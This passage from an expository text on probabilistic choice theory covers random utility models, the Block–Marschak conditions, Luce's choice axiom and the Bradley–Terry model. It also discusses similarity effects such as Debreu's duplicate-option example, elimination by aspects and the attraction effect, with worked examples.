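In the 1950s, economists including Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, Jacob Marschak and Richard Quandt tried to describe consumers in terms of probabilities, as *Probabilising the consumer* recounts. In 1960, Marschak and H. D. Block studied the general form of Thurstone's idea, the *random utility model*, in which each option gets a random value and the chooser takes the option on the menu with the highest value. The values may have any joint distribution, so Thurstone's model is a special case.

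Exact ties would leave the choice undetermined. As *Random Non-Expected Utility* (2020) notes, a model in which people choose one option at a time must either give ties zero probability or add a rule for breaking them. If ties have zero probability and there are finitely many options, each draw of values ranks the options strictly. Adding up the probabilities of the draws that produce each ranking gives a probability distribution over rankings. The size of the gaps between the values has no further effect on choices.

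The reverse also works. Given any distribution over rankings, draw one and assign the value 1 to its last option, 2 to the next, and so on up. A random utility model on a finite set without ties is therefore just a probability distribution over rankings. If P(x, S) is the probability of choosing x from menu S, then

P(x, S) = the total probability of the rankings that put x above every other member of S.

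The diner from the first section chooses soup over salad 60 per cent of the time, and with fish on the menu takes fish 50 per cent of the time, soup 30 and salad 20. This distribution is one of several that fit:

| Ranking | Probability |
|---|---|
| soup, salad, fish | 0.1 |
| soup, fish, salad | 0.2 |
| salad, soup, fish | 0.1 |
| salad, fish, soup | 0.1 |
| fish, soup, salad | 0.3 |
| fish, salad, soup | 0.2 |

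Soup is above salad in the first, second and fifth rankings, which have a total probability of 0.6. It is at the top of only the first two, which have a total probability of 0.3.

Random utility models in general allow patterns of choice that are impossible in Case V. In Case V, an option is chosen over another more than half the time only if it is higher on the scale, so these majority preferences cannot form a cycle. They can form one if, before each choice, a person draws one of Condorcet's three rankings, ABC, BCA and CAB, with equal probability and follows it. This person will choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each two-thirds of the time.

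Cycles of this kind also occur in experiments. In *Measuring Stochastic Rationality*, Ok and Tserenjigmid (2023) examined the choices of 26 people from two earlier studies. Four of them violated even the weakest probabilistic version of transitivity, which requires that if x is chosen over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, then x is chosen over z at least half the time. Their choices still fitted a random utility model.

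### Regularity

Regularity, the condition that Pattanaik and Peleg imposed on lotteries, requires that adding an option never raise the probability of choosing another. In symbols, for any x in S and any new option z,

P(x, S) ≥ P(x, S ∪ {z}).

Every random utility model satisfies regularity. A ranking that puts x above z and the rest of S also puts x above the rest of S, so every ranking that leads to x on the larger menu also leads to x on the smaller one. Adding z brings in no new rankings, so it cannot make x more likely to be chosen. The proof does not depend on the shape of the distribution or on any correlation between the values, so a single reliable violation of regularity rules out the whole class of models.

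Maximal lotteries violate regularity, so no random utility model can reproduce them. Random dictatorship fits such a model because it selects a voter's ranking at random and chooses its top option.

### The Block–Marschak conditions

Regularity is necessary for a random utility model, but with four or more options it is not sufficient. Suppose a diner chooses soup over salad 50 per cent of the time. Adding either fish or pasta to the menu reduces soup's share to 40 per cent, and adding both reduces it to 20. This satisfies regularity, since soup's share never rises, but no random utility model can produce it. Whenever soup beats salad but is not chosen from the full menu, fish or pasta must have higher utility than soup. Adding both can therefore reduce soup's share by at most the sum of the two separate reductions, which is 20 percentage points, but here the share falls by 30.

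The *Block–Marschak conditions* generalise this reasoning. For a menu T that contains x, define

q(x, T) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) P(x, S),

where the sum is over every menu S that contains all of T, and |S| is the number of options in S. In a random utility model, q(x, T) is the probability that the options ranked below x are exactly the other members of T. In the example with three dishes, q(soup, {soup, salad}) is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, which is the probability of the ranking fish, soup, salad. A probability cannot be negative, so each q(x, T) must be at least zero. For the diner with four dishes it is 0.5 − 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.2 = −0.1.

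Jean-Claude Falmagne proved in 1978 that nothing more is needed.

**Falmagne's theorem.** Choice probabilities for every menu from a finite set come from a random utility model if and only if every q(x, T) is at least zero.

*Frame-dependent Random Utility* (2025) credits Block and Marschak with proving that the conditions are necessary. *Adjacencies on random ordering polytopes and flow polytopes* (Doignon and Saito, 2022) credits Block and Marschak only with the case where T has two members, and Falmagne with the other cases.

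Doignon and Saito also present a short proof that Samuel Fiorini published in 2004. Fiorini represents each ranking as a route from the empty set to the full set, adding options one at a time from worst to best. In this network, q(x, T) is the amount that flows along the step where adding x completes T. Because the choice probabilities on each menu add up to one, the flow into any intermediate set equals the flow out. By a standard network theorem, such a flow can be divided among complete routes if it is never negative. The amount on each route is the probability of that ranking.

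Falmagne's theorem requires data from every menu, which experiments rarely provide. Daniel McFadden and Marcel Richter found a condition that also applies to incomplete data, but according to *Random Utility with Unobservable Alternatives* (2023), it generally involves infinitely many inequalities. When people choose only between pairs, Doignon and Saito think a manageable test for large sets of options is unattainable, because a related problem is computationally intractable.

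### One person who wavers, or many who disagree

The rankings in a random utility model can belong to one person on different occasions or to different people. Psychologists who study repeated judgements usually assume that one person's ranking varies from occasion to occasion. Economists who study consumer demand usually assume that each person has a fixed ranking, and that the choice looks random only because the observer does not know the chooser's ranking.

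Pooled frequencies, such as the 70 judgements out of 100 in the first section, often cannot distinguish firm disagreement between people from wavering within each person. Asking everyone a second time would help. People with firm views will all repeat their answers, but if each person independently chooses the more popular item with probability 0.7 every time, only about 58 per cent will (0.7² + 0.3²). People may also repeat an answer because they remember it, so the second question should be delayed or disguised. The effect of practice could also help distinguish the two. Thurstone thought that practice probably narrows the dispersions, so that people tell two lights apart more reliably although neither looks brighter than before. Practice of this kind should reduce wavering but not firm disagreement.

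Most data do not allow such tests. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) explains that researchers rely on pooled choices because they can rarely get each person to make many repeated decisions over all pairs. It also finds that differences between people are enough to account well for choices that a model with one common set of utilities cannot explain. Koyejo notes in the course slides *Human Preference Models* that most machine-learning applications also fit one model to everybody.

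There is a further possibility, that the people have no rankings at all. Caliari and Petri (2024), in *Irrational Random Utility Models*, describe four kinds of diner, all of whom avoid frogs' legs:

| Diner | From chicken and steak | From chicken, steak and frogs' legs |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers chicken | chicken | chicken |
| Prefers steak | steak | steak |
| Switches to steak | chicken | steak |
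| Switches to chicken | steak | chicken |

A population split equally between the first two kinds, who have stable rankings, takes chicken half the time from both menus. So does a population split equally between the last two kinds, who have no stable ranking. The frequencies are sometimes more informative. If chicken's share is 51 per cent on both menus, at least 2 per cent of the diners must consistently prefer chicken.

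Even if everyone does have a fixed ranking, the frequencies may not show which rankings go together. Compare two populations, each split equally between two rankings of soup, salad, fish and pasta:

| Population | Half the people | The other half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | soup, salad, fish, pasta | salad, soup, pasta, fish |
| 2 | soup, salad, pasta, fish | salad, soup, fish, pasta |

Both populations produce the same frequencies on every menu. The people who prefer soup to salad also prefer fish to pasta in the first population, but pasta to fish in the second. A caterer planning two set meals would need to know which population was coming.

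The source of the randomness matters most when someone uses the frequencies to decide what is best for a group. If everyone shares one scale and the variation is error, more judgements give a better estimate of that scale, and choosing the option higher on it serves everyone. If people have firm and opposed views, more judgements only give a more precise count of each side. Following the majority then means that the same people lose each time, and Arrow's conditions address questions such as whether that is acceptable.

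Choice frequencies can also mislead about average utility. Suppose we can compare people's utilities, and that 70 out of 100 people value A one point above B, while the other 30 value B five points above A. B is better by 0.8 points on average. Case V, fitted to the 70 per cent of choices that favour A, puts A ahead by 0.74 dispersion units. If the 30 preferred B by only one point, A would be better by 0.4 points on average, but the choices and the fitted gap would be the same. The error comes from fitting one normal distribution to a split population, and choice frequencies for only two options cannot reveal it.

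Even when all the choices come from one person, the variation may not be error. Ok and Tserenjigmid imagine a politician who tosses a coin before each statement to decide whether to speak as a committed republican or as a socialist. His choices fit a random utility model perfectly, but most people would call him inconsistent. An average of his two positions might be one that he never takes, so estimating it more precisely would not reveal what he really wants.

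## Luce's choice axiom and the formula it implies

Thurstone derived choice probabilities from responses inside the chooser. Luce started instead with the probabilities themselves, which an experimenter can estimate, and asked how those on one menu should relate to those on another. The condition he proposed in his 1959 book, *Individual Choice Behavior*, allows only one formula for these probabilities.

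### The axiom and constant odds

Let A be a menu, let B be a smaller menu contained in it, and let P(B, A) be the probability that a person choosing from A takes something in B. *Luce's choice axiom* requires that for every such A and B, and every option x in B,

P(x, A) = P(x, B) · P(B, A).

The right-hand side describes a person choosing in two stages, first narrowing A down to B and then picking x from B. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth explain in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) that Luce expected the result of a complex decision to depend on how people group the options. He defended the axiom for simple decisions, where grouping should make no difference.

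If all the probabilities are positive, the axiom is equivalent to *constant odds*, which means that the odds of choosing x over y are the same on every menu that contains both:

P(x, A) / P(y, A) = P(x, B) / P(y, B).

To derive constant odds from the axiom, write the axiom once for x and once for y, and divide the first equation by the second. The factor P(B, A) cancels. For the converse, rearrange the odds equation to get

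P(y, A) = P(y, B) · P(x, A) / P(x, B)

for every y in B, and add up these equations. The left-hand sides add up to P(B, A). On the right, the probabilities P(y, B) add up to one, which leaves P(x, A) / P(x, B). Multiplying both sides by P(x, B) gives the axiom.

For the diner from the first section, the odds of soup over salad are 3 to 2 with or without fish on the menu. Many authors call constant odds "independence of irrelevant alternatives". *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues, 2021) uses "odds independence" instead, because the more popular name has other meanings.

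### Luce's theorem

**Luce's theorem.** If all choice probabilities are positive, they satisfy Luce's axiom if and only if every option x has a positive weight v(x) such that, for every menu S,

P(x, S) = v(x) / Σ v(y),

where the sum is over all the options y in S. The weights are unique except that one can multiply them all by the same positive number.

The proof is short when there are finitely many options. Let X be the menu that contains them all.

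1. Define v(x) as P(x, X), the probability of choosing x when everything is available.
2. By the axiom, P(x, X) = P(x, S) · P(S, X), so P(x, S) = P(x, X) / P(S, X).
3. The numerator is v(x), and P(S, X) is the sum of v(y) over the options in S. This gives the formula.
4. Conversely, the formula makes the odds of x over y equal to v(x) / v(y) on every menu. The odds are therefore constant, and the axiom holds.
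5. If another set of weights w also fits, then w(x) / w(y) and v(x) / v(y) both equal the odds of x over y. The ratio w(x) / v(x) is therefore the same for every option.

It is enough to assume positive probabilities on menus of two, as Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues show. Suppose a person never chose x from a larger menu A. For any other option y in A, the axiom with B = {x, y} gives

0 = P(x, {x, y}) · (P(x, A) + P(y, A)).

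The first factor is positive, so P(y, A) must be zero. This would be true of every option in A, but the probabilities have to add up to one.

The axiom is restrictive. Ten options can form 1,013 menus of two or more, and without any theory, 4,097 choice probabilities could vary freely. Under Luce's axiom, nine numbers determine all the choice probabilities.

Replacing each weight with its logarithm, u(x) = log v(x), gives the equivalent formula

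P(x, S) = e^u(x) / Σ e^u(y).

Economists call this the multinomial logit model, and neuroscientists and computer scientists call it the softmax function. Multiplying all the weights by a constant adds the same amount to each of their logarithms, so only differences between the logarithms affect the choice probabilities.

### Weights of 3, 2 and 1

Suppose a café offers coffee, tea and milk, and a customer's weights for them are 3, 2 and 1. The formula gives these probabilities:

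| Menu | Coffee | Tea | Milk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee, tea and milk | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Coffee and tea | 3/5 | 2/5 | – |
| Coffee and milk | 3/4 | – | 1/4 |
| Tea and milk | – | 2/3 | 1/3 |

When the café runs out of milk, coffee gains 1/10 and tea gains 1/15, which splits milk's 1/6 in the ratio 3 to 2. Both probabilities grow by a fifth, so the odds of coffee over tea do not change. The same would happen if the third drink were decaffeinated coffee with a weight of 1, although one might expect most of its drinkers to switch to ordinary coffee.

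### The product rule and the Bradley–Terry model

On menus of two, Luce's formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model:

P(x beats y) = v(x) / (v(x) + v(y)).

It implies the *product rule*, which requires that for any three options

P(x beats y) · P(y beats z) · P(z beats x) = P(x beats z) · P(z beats y) · P(y beats x).

Both sides equal v(x)v(y)v(z) divided by the same three sums. In the café, one side is 3/5 × 2/3 × 1/4 and the other is 3/4 × 1/3 × 2/5, and both equal 1/10. In three independent comparisons, cycles in the two directions are therefore equally likely. The person in the previous section who draws one of Condorcet's three rankings before each choice violates the rule, because the two products are 8/27 and 1/27.

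Rearranging the product rule shows that odds multiply along a chain. The odds of coffee over tea are 3 to 2 and those of tea over milk are 2 to 1, so the odds of coffee over milk are 3/2 × 2, or 3 to 1. The product rule is therefore enough to derive the Bradley–Terry model. We can pick any option r, give it a weight of 1, and let the weight v(x) of every other option x be its odds over r. The odds of x over y then equal v(x) / v(y) by the product rule.

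Hamilton and colleagues describe an argument for the rule, published by Thomas Jech in 1983. Suppose two teams, i and k, never meet, but both play j. Jech counts i as having beaten k if i beats j and j beats k, counts k as having beaten i if k beats j and j beats i, and otherwise draws no conclusion. The odds of i over k are then the product of the odds of i over j and of j over k. Jech thought this led to the only correct way to compare teams in an incomplete tournament, a claim that Hamilton and colleagues find "a little bold".

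The model is older than Luce's axiom. Ernst Zermelo published it in 1928 as a way of rating chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. The Elo ratings that chess players use today are closely related.

Fitting the model means finding the weights that make the observed results most probable. If w(x) is the number of comparisons that x wins and m(x, y) is the number of times x meets y, the probability of a particular list of results is

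Π v(x)^w(x) / Π (v(x) + v(y))^m(x, y),

where the first product is over options and the second over pairs. Once it is settled who plays whom, the results enter this expression only through each option's total number of wins. A player who beats the champion and loses to a beginner gets the same rating as one who does the reverse against the same opponents. A player who wins every game has no finite rating, because a higher weight always fits the results better. To get finite estimates for all players, it must be true that however one divides them into two groups, each group has at least one win against the other.

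The Bradley–Terry model's predictions for pairs are very close to those of Thurstone's Case V. In the earlier example, where A beats B and B beats C with probability 0.76 each, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that A beats C with probability 0.91, and Case V predicts 0.92. Even if the first two probabilities were known exactly, detecting the difference reliably would take more than two thousand comparisons of A and C.

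### Rankings built one choice at a time

Luce's formula also yields a model of whole rankings. Suppose the customer chooses a drink from the full menu and puts it first, then chooses from the remaining drinks and puts that one second, and so on. If every choice follows Luce's formula with the same weights, the result is the *Plackett–Luce model*, named after Luce and the statistician Robin Plackett. The probability of the ranking x₁, x₂, …, xₙ is the product, over all positions k, of

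v(xₖ) / (v(xₖ) + v(xₖ₊₁) + … + v(xₙ)).

| Ranking | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee, tea, milk | 1/2 × 2/3 | 20/60 |
| Coffee, milk, tea | 1/2 × 1/3 | 10/60 |
| Tea, coffee, milk | 1/3 × 3/4 | 15/60 |
| Tea, milk, coffee | 1/3 × 1/4 | 5/60 |
| Milk, coffee, tea | 1/6 × 3/5 | 6/60 |
| Milk, tea, coffee | 1/6 × 2/5 | 4/60 |

Coffee is above tea in the first, second and fifth rankings, whose probabilities add up to 36/60, or 3/5. Luce's formula gives coffee the same probability when only coffee and tea are available. In general, drawing a ranking from the Plackett–Luce model and taking the highest-ranked drink on the menu reproduces Luce's probabilities on every menu, so Luce's model is a random utility model.

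### Options that people never choose

Luce's theorem assumes that each option on a menu has some chance of being chosen. Horan observes in *Extended Luce Rules* that real data almost always include options that nobody chooses. Giving such an option a weight of zero doesn't solve the problem. Someone may never choose milk when coffee is available but choose it when the only alternative is water. If milk had a weight of zero, they would never choose it over water either.

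The axiom still makes sense when some probabilities are zero, because it multiplies probabilities and never divides by them. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that it then describes a choice in two steps. The person has a fixed ranking, possibly with ties, and keeps only the highest-ranked options on the menu. The person then chooses among those with probabilities given by Luce's formula with positive weights. For example, a customer might rank coffee and tea equal first, milk below them and water last. The customer never takes milk when coffee or tea is available, always takes milk over water, and chooses coffee over tea with odds of 3 to 2.

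This still excludes a natural pattern. Suppose a customer chooses coffee over tea 60 per cent of the time and tea over milk 67 per cent of the time, but prefers coffee to milk so strongly that they never choose milk over coffee. The first two facts require all three drinks to be tied in the ranking, but the third requires coffee to rank above milk. Several economists have therefore proposed models in which people first discard options that fall too far below the best and then choose among the rest according to Luce's formula. With limited data, it is also hard to tell whether a person would never choose an option or would choose it one time in a thousand.

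### The noise that gives Luce's formula

Luce's axiom makes no reference to what happens in the chooser's mind, but Thurstone's model can produce the same probabilities if the responses have the right distribution. Eric Holman and Anthony Marley found one that works on menus of any size, the *double exponential* or *Gumbel* distribution, under which

P(X ≤ x) = exp(−e^(−x)).

The double exponential distribution has a single peak like the normal distribution, but its right tail is longer than its left. As in Case V, the response to option i is its position on the scale plus noise, Uᵢ = uᵢ + Xᵢ, but the noise terms are independent and double exponential. Yellott gives a short proof that this leads to Luce's formula with weights vᵢ = e^uᵢ.

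1. Let Yᵢ = e^(−Xᵢ). Then P(Yᵢ > t) = P(Xᵢ < −log t) = e^(−t), so Yᵢ has an exponential distribution, the standard model for the time until a random event.
2. Since Yᵢ / vᵢ = e^(−Uᵢ), the option with the largest response is the one with the smallest Yᵢ / vᵢ.
3. The probability that Yᵢ / vᵢ exceeds t is e^(−vᵢt), so it is the waiting time for an event that occurs at an average rate of vᵢ.
4. Option i wins if its event occurs at some time t and all the others on the menu occur later. If V is the sum of the weights on the menu, the probability of this is

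∫ vᵢ e^(−vᵢt) · Π e^(−vⱼt) dt = vᵢ ∫ e^(−Vt) dt = vᵢ / V,

where the product is over the other options and the integrals run from zero to infinity.

The proof models the choice as a race. If buses on three lines arrive at random, at average rates of three, two and one an hour, the first bus to arrive belongs to the busiest line half the time, to the second line a third of the time and to the third line a sixth of the time. The remaining wait for a bus doesn't depend on how long someone has already waited, so after the first bus comes, the other two lines' chances of arriving next are still proportional to their rates. The order in which the three lines first appear therefore follows the Plackett–Luce model.

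Thurstone had no particular reason to consider this distribution, which became prominent in statistics only after 1928. In 1967, W. A. Thompson and J. Singh suggested a psychological interpretation in which each response combines a large number of small stimuli. If the response is the average of the stimuli, it will be approximately normal, as in Thurstone's model. If it is the strongest of them, it will follow one of three extreme-value distributions, all of which lead to the Bradley–Terry model for pairs. For many common types of stimuli, that distribution is the double exponential.

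If people choose the best option by taking the largest response and the worst by taking the smallest, the two kinds of choice cannot both satisfy the axiom unless all options are equally likely to win. This follows from the lopsided shape of the double exponential distribution, though Luce proved it in 1959, before anyone had connected his axiom with that distribution. In the table of rankings, milk is below tea with odds of 2 to 1, but the odds that milk rather than tea comes last of all three are 35 to 16, or about 2.2 to 1. Yellott explains that choosing the smallest response reverses the noise as well as the scale, and reversed double exponential noise is no longer double exponential. The conflict disappears if people looking for the worst option reverse only the scale values and add fresh noise of the original kind.

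### What choices reveal about the noise

Holman and Marley left open whether any other noise would give Luce's formula. Yellott settled this in 1977 for models with independent noise that has the same distribution for every option. He found that the answer depends on menu size.

With pairs, only the difference between two noise terms matters. Ernest Adams and Samuel Messick had shown in 1957 that the model agrees with Luce's axiom on pairs exactly when this difference has a logistic distribution. Double exponential noise has this property, but so does its mirror image, with the long tail on the left, because reversing both terms does not change the distribution of their difference. The two kinds of noise therefore give the same probabilities for every pair. On the full café menu they do not:

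| Noise | Coffee | Tea | Milk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double exponential | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Mirror image | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

The mirror image corresponds to drawing random lifetimes with averages of three, two and one hours and picking the one that lasts longest. R. G. Laha had shown in 1964 that some distributions other than the double exponential and its mirror image also give logistic differences. Yellott remarks that the formula for one of them fills at least a page and that nobody would want to base a theory of choice on it. Its existence still shows that pair comparisons alone cannot establish that the noise is double exponential.

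Normal noise is an exception. Harald Cramér proved in 1936 that if the sum or difference of two independent variables is normal, both variables must be normal. So if the noise is independent and all pair comparisons fit Case V exactly, the noise must be normal. Thurstone had apparently assumed this in 1927.

Yellott proved that Luce's axiom holds on all menus of two and three options only if the noise is double exponential. The menus of three are needed because choices from them depend on two differences at once, such as X₂ − X₁ and X₃ − X₁. Both differences contain X₁, and their joint distribution determines the shape of the noise, which the distribution of a single difference does not.

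### Duplicating the whole menu

Yellott also looked for a simpler assumption that might have led Thurstone to the double exponential distribution. Suppose the café puts out two identical cups of coffee, two of tea and two glasses of milk, and the customer may still take only one drink. It seems reasonable that the probability of taking either cup of coffee should be the same as the probability of taking coffee before, and that this should hold for any number of copies, as long as it is the same for every drink. Luce's formula has this property, because with k copies of each drink the probability of taking coffee is 3k / 6k, which is still 1/2.

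In most Thurstone models, the choice probabilities change when each drink is offered in k identical cups instead of one. Every cup gets its own independent noise, so each drink is represented by the best of its k draws. With normal noise, the best of many draws varies less than a single draw, so the gap between two drinks on the scale matters more. If coffee is one unit above tea in Case V, the customer takes coffee with probability 0.76 when there is one cup of each, 0.80 when there are two and 0.89 when there are ten.

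With double exponential noise, the probability that the best of k draws is at most x is

exp(−e^(−x))^k = exp(−k e^(−x)) = exp(−e^(−(x − log k))).

This is the original distribution shifted up by log k. Every drink shifts by the same amount, so the choice probabilities stay the same. Yellott proved that no other noise distribution has this property for all menus and every k. So if a Thurstone model has independent noise, and its choice probabilities never change when every option is duplicated the same number of times, it must satisfy Luce's axiom.

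The argument's weak point is its assumption that identical cups have independent noise. If a customer's taste for coffee varies from day to day, it should rise or fall for all the cups together. Copies of the same drink would then have the same noise, and duplicating the menu would make no difference under any distribution, including the normal. Someone who finds the duplication principle convincing can keep Thurstone's normal curve by giving up independence between copies.

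### What pairs can and cannot test

Testing whether odds are constant requires two different menus that contain the same two options. Only one two-option menu contains both coffee and tea, so pair comparisons alone can't provide this test. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection*, note that Luce's axiom places no restriction on such data. Pair comparisons can test the product rule, and a clear violation refutes Luce's model. But even data that satisfy the rule perfectly give no information about whether the odds of coffee over tea stay the same when milk is available.

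A model that the biologist Richard Dawkins proposed in 1969 shows that a good fit to data on pairs can be misleading. Each option has a threshold, which is lower for more attractive options, and the chooser has a level of excitation that varies randomly. If the level exceeds only one threshold, the chooser takes that option. If it exceeds several, the chooser takes one of those options at random, and if it exceeds none, the level is drawn again. When A beats B and B beats C with probability 0.76, this model predicts that A beats C with probability 0.88, close to the 0.91 and 0.92 that the other two models predict. Yellott reports that all three models fitted Dawkins's extensive data on pairs very well.

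With three options, the models make different kinds of predictions. Suppose people choose milk over coffee a quarter of the time, and tea's popularity is somewhere between theirs. In Dawkins's model, milk gets exactly 1/6 of the choices from all three, however popular tea is within that range. In Luce's model, milk's share is 1/5 if tea is as unpopular as milk and 1/7 if it is as popular as coffee. Yellott considers the prediction of Dawkins's model much too strong to be generally true, but no experiment limited to pairs could have tested it.

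Developers who train a reward model on pairs of answers are in the same position. They can use the fitted scores to predict which of four answers people would choose, but the prediction relies on constant odds. They can't test that assumption by collecting more pairs, so they also need some choices from larger menus. Luce warned that such a test needs large samples, because estimated odds are unstable when one option is rarely chosen.

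Alós-Ferrer and Mihm extend the product rule to data from any collection of menus, even an incomplete one. They consider cycles, which are chains of options that return to their starting point and in which each option appears with the next on some observed menu. They prove that the data fit Luce's formula if and only if the odds at each step multiply to one around every such cycle. When this holds, every chain from a reference option to a given option has the same product of odds, which can therefore define that option's weight. To cover options with zero probability, the rule leaves an option out of the chain on any menu where nobody chooses it.

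Suppose researchers have data on the menu of coffee, tea and milk, and on each of these drinks paired with water. They cannot apply Luce's axiom or the product rule for pairs, because they lack the necessary menus. But the general rule still implies that if people choose coffee over water more often than they choose tea over water, they also choose coffee more often than tea from the menu of three.

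Some experiments cannot refute Luce's model whatever people choose. In a *star design*, people choose between a reference option and each of the other options, but never between two of the others. Luce's model requires the odds around any cycle of comparisons to multiply to one, and a star design has no cycles. Setting each option's weight to its odds against the reference therefore reproduces the data. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm say that star designs are common in economics and psychology. Adding one comparison between two of the other options creates a cycle, which makes the model testable. If the menus fall into separate groups with no options in common, the data don't determine how the weights in one group compare with those in another.

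## Why similar options break Luce's axiom

In a 1960 review of Luce's book, the economist Gérard Debreu gave a counterexample to the axiom. A listener can choose between two recordings of the same Beethoven symphony, under different conductors, and one recording of a piece by Debussy. The listener may be equally likely to choose either recording from any pair. When all three are available, the listener is still choosing mainly between Beethoven and Debussy, and has no reason to want Debussy less because there is a second recording of the symphony.

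Later writers moved the example from records to transport. Blavatskyy (2023) tells it with a car, a blue bus and a red bus:

| | Car and blue bus | All three, according to Luce | All three, more plausibly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Blue bus | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Red bus | – | 1/3 | 1/4 |

If every pair is an even choice, all three weights are equal, so Luce's formula gives each option a probability of one third. But a commuter who doesn't care about colour will take the car as often as before and split the bus days between the two buses. The odds of the car over the blue bus then rise from 1 to 2, although Luce's axiom requires them to stay the same.

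Adding more copies makes the error larger. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014), in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, imagine buses in three colours and a train. When only one bus runs, whatever its colour, a traveller chooses it over the train 60 per cent of the time. If all three buses run and colour doesn't matter, each bus gets 20 per cent and the train keeps 40. Luce's formula gives each bus a weight of 3 and the train a weight of 2, so the train gets 2/11, or 18 per cent. The formula therefore predicts that the train would lose more than half its passengers just because the buses came in three colours instead of one.

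One defense of the axiom is to count the two buses as one option, but this requires a rule for when two options become one. Suppose the company repaints the red bus a little bluer every week. Under Luce's formula, the two buses together keep 2/3 of the commuter's trips as long as they count as different options, and their share falls to 1/2 once they count as the same one. Ahn, Echenique and Saito (2015), in *Average choice*, connect Debreu's example with this sudden drop, which occurs however smoothly the weights vary.

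People differ in what they care about, so physical resemblance isn't enough to tell whether two options are duplicates. Gul and colleagues therefore define duplicates by behaviour. Two options are duplicates if replacing one with the other never changes the probability of choosing anything else. For someone who cares only about colour, a red bus could be a duplicate of a red train but not of a blue bus.

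### Pooling people who each obey the axiom

Debreu's listener is one person, but constant odds can also fail in a population where every individual satisfies Luce's axiom. Suppose a restaurant offers steak (A), lentil curry (B) and mushroom risotto (C). Half the diners have weights of 8, 1 and 1 for the three dishes, and the other half have weights of 1, 8 and 8.

| | A from {A, B} | B from {A, B} | A from all three | B from all three | C from all three |
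|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 0.889 | 0.111 | 0.800 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Second group | 0.111 | 0.889 | 0.059 | 0.471 | 0.471 |
| Everyone | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.429 | 0.285 | 0.285 |

The odds of steak over curry are 8 to 1 in the first group and 1 to 8 in the second, with or without risotto. For the restaurant as a whole, they are 1 to 1 without risotto and about 1.5 to 1 with it. Adding risotto lowers curry's share by 21 percentage points and steak's by only 7, because risotto appeals to the people who like curry.

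Pair comparisons would not reveal any of this. The population splits evenly on each pair of dishes, so the pooled data satisfy the product rule exactly, and the Bradley–Terry model fits them with three equal scores. With those scores, Luce's formula predicts that a third of the diners will choose steak from the full menu, but 43 per cent do. One person whose mood switches at random between the two sets of weights would produce the same frequencies. A failure of constant odds in pooled data does not show that any individual violates the axiom at a given moment.

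### Comparing near-copies

Similarity also affects choices between two options. Suppose two buses are identical except that one gives its passengers a free newspaper. A commuter offered the plain bus or a car takes each half the time. The newspaper will hardly change that, so perhaps the commuter takes the newspaper bus over the car 51 per cent of the time. Luce's product rule then implies that the commuter would choose the newspaper bus over the plain bus only 51 per cent of the time. But anyone with any use for a newspaper would choose the newspaper bus almost every time, because the buses are otherwise the same.

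The example violates *strong stochastic transitivity*. Under this condition, if x beats y at least half the time and y beats z at least half the time, then x beats z at least as often as x beats y and at least as often as y beats z. The newspaper bus nearly always beats the plain bus, which ties with the car, so it should nearly always beat the car as well. Luce's model and Thurstone's Case V both imply this condition. *Rational Imprecision* (Steverson, Brandenburger and Glimcher, 2016) cites a 2006 survey in which Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers found frequent violations in many different circumstances. Violations of the weak version, which requires only that x beat z at least half the time, were rare.

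In 1963, Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak studied choices among very similar options. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) cites their study as early evidence that people distinguish between similar options more sharply when they compare them in pairs, and reports the same pattern in votes on chatbot answers. It also cites a 1971 experiment by David Rumelhart and James Greeno, in which students said which of two celebrities they would rather talk to for an hour. The nine celebrities were three politicians, three athletes and three film stars. A model in which the pair's shared features cancel out described the answers better than Luce's formula did.

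### Elimination by aspects

In 1972 the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed a theory of choice in which features shared by all the options don't affect the decision. His model, called *elimination by aspects*, treats each option as a collection of features, or aspects, each with a weight. The chooser follows these steps.

1. Ignore any aspect that all the remaining options share.
2. Pick one of the other aspects at random, with probability proportional to its weight.
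3. Discard every option that lacks it.
4. Repeat until one option is left.

Suppose the car's own advantages have a total weight of 10, the advantages common to both buses have a weight of 9, and each bus's colour has a weight of 1. The choice between the car and the red bus is even, because each has a total weight of 10. The choice between the buses is also even, because only their colours count. When all three are available, the weights total 21, and the commuter chooses the car with probability 10/21, or 48 per cent. Each bus has a probability of 26 per cent, which is 1/21 for its colour plus half of the 9/21 chance that the commuter first picks an advantage both buses share. These figures are close to Debreu's answer. The model also accounts for the newspaper example, because the newspaper is the only aspect that can decide between the two otherwise identical buses. If no two options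 share an aspect, elimination by aspects reduces to Luce's formula.

Tversky tested constant odds with dot patterns, profiles of college applicants, and gambles. The odds stayed roughly constant for the dots. For the applicants and gambles, a new option drew more choices from the option it resembled than constant odds would predict. This suggests that Luce's axiom works better when options differ mainly in a single quantity, such as the number of dots, than when people have to weigh one attribute against another.

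### The attraction effect

In 1982, Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported an effect in the opposite direction. People chose among products such as cars, restaurants and beers, each described by two attributes. Each choice included two options that were good in different ways. The researchers then added a decoy that was worse than one of the two, called the target, but not clearly worse than the other. Adding the decoy could increase the target's share of the choices.

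In an invented example, a shop sells a cheap camera and a better one, and 60 per cent of customers buy the cheap camera. The shop then adds a third camera, a decoy, which costs more than the better one and takes slightly worse pictures, though still better than the cheap one's. Now 48 per cent buy the cheap camera, 50 per cent the better one and 2 per cent the decoy.

The decoy has raised the better camera's share from 40 to 50 per cent. This violates regularity, which every random utility model satisfies, so the *attraction effect* counts against the whole class, including Thurstone's model and elimination by aspects. To explain it, a theory has to let the menu change how people compare the two original cameras. This conclusion depends on the same population facing both menus. If the shop stocks the decoy only at weekends, for instance, weekend customers might have different tastes.

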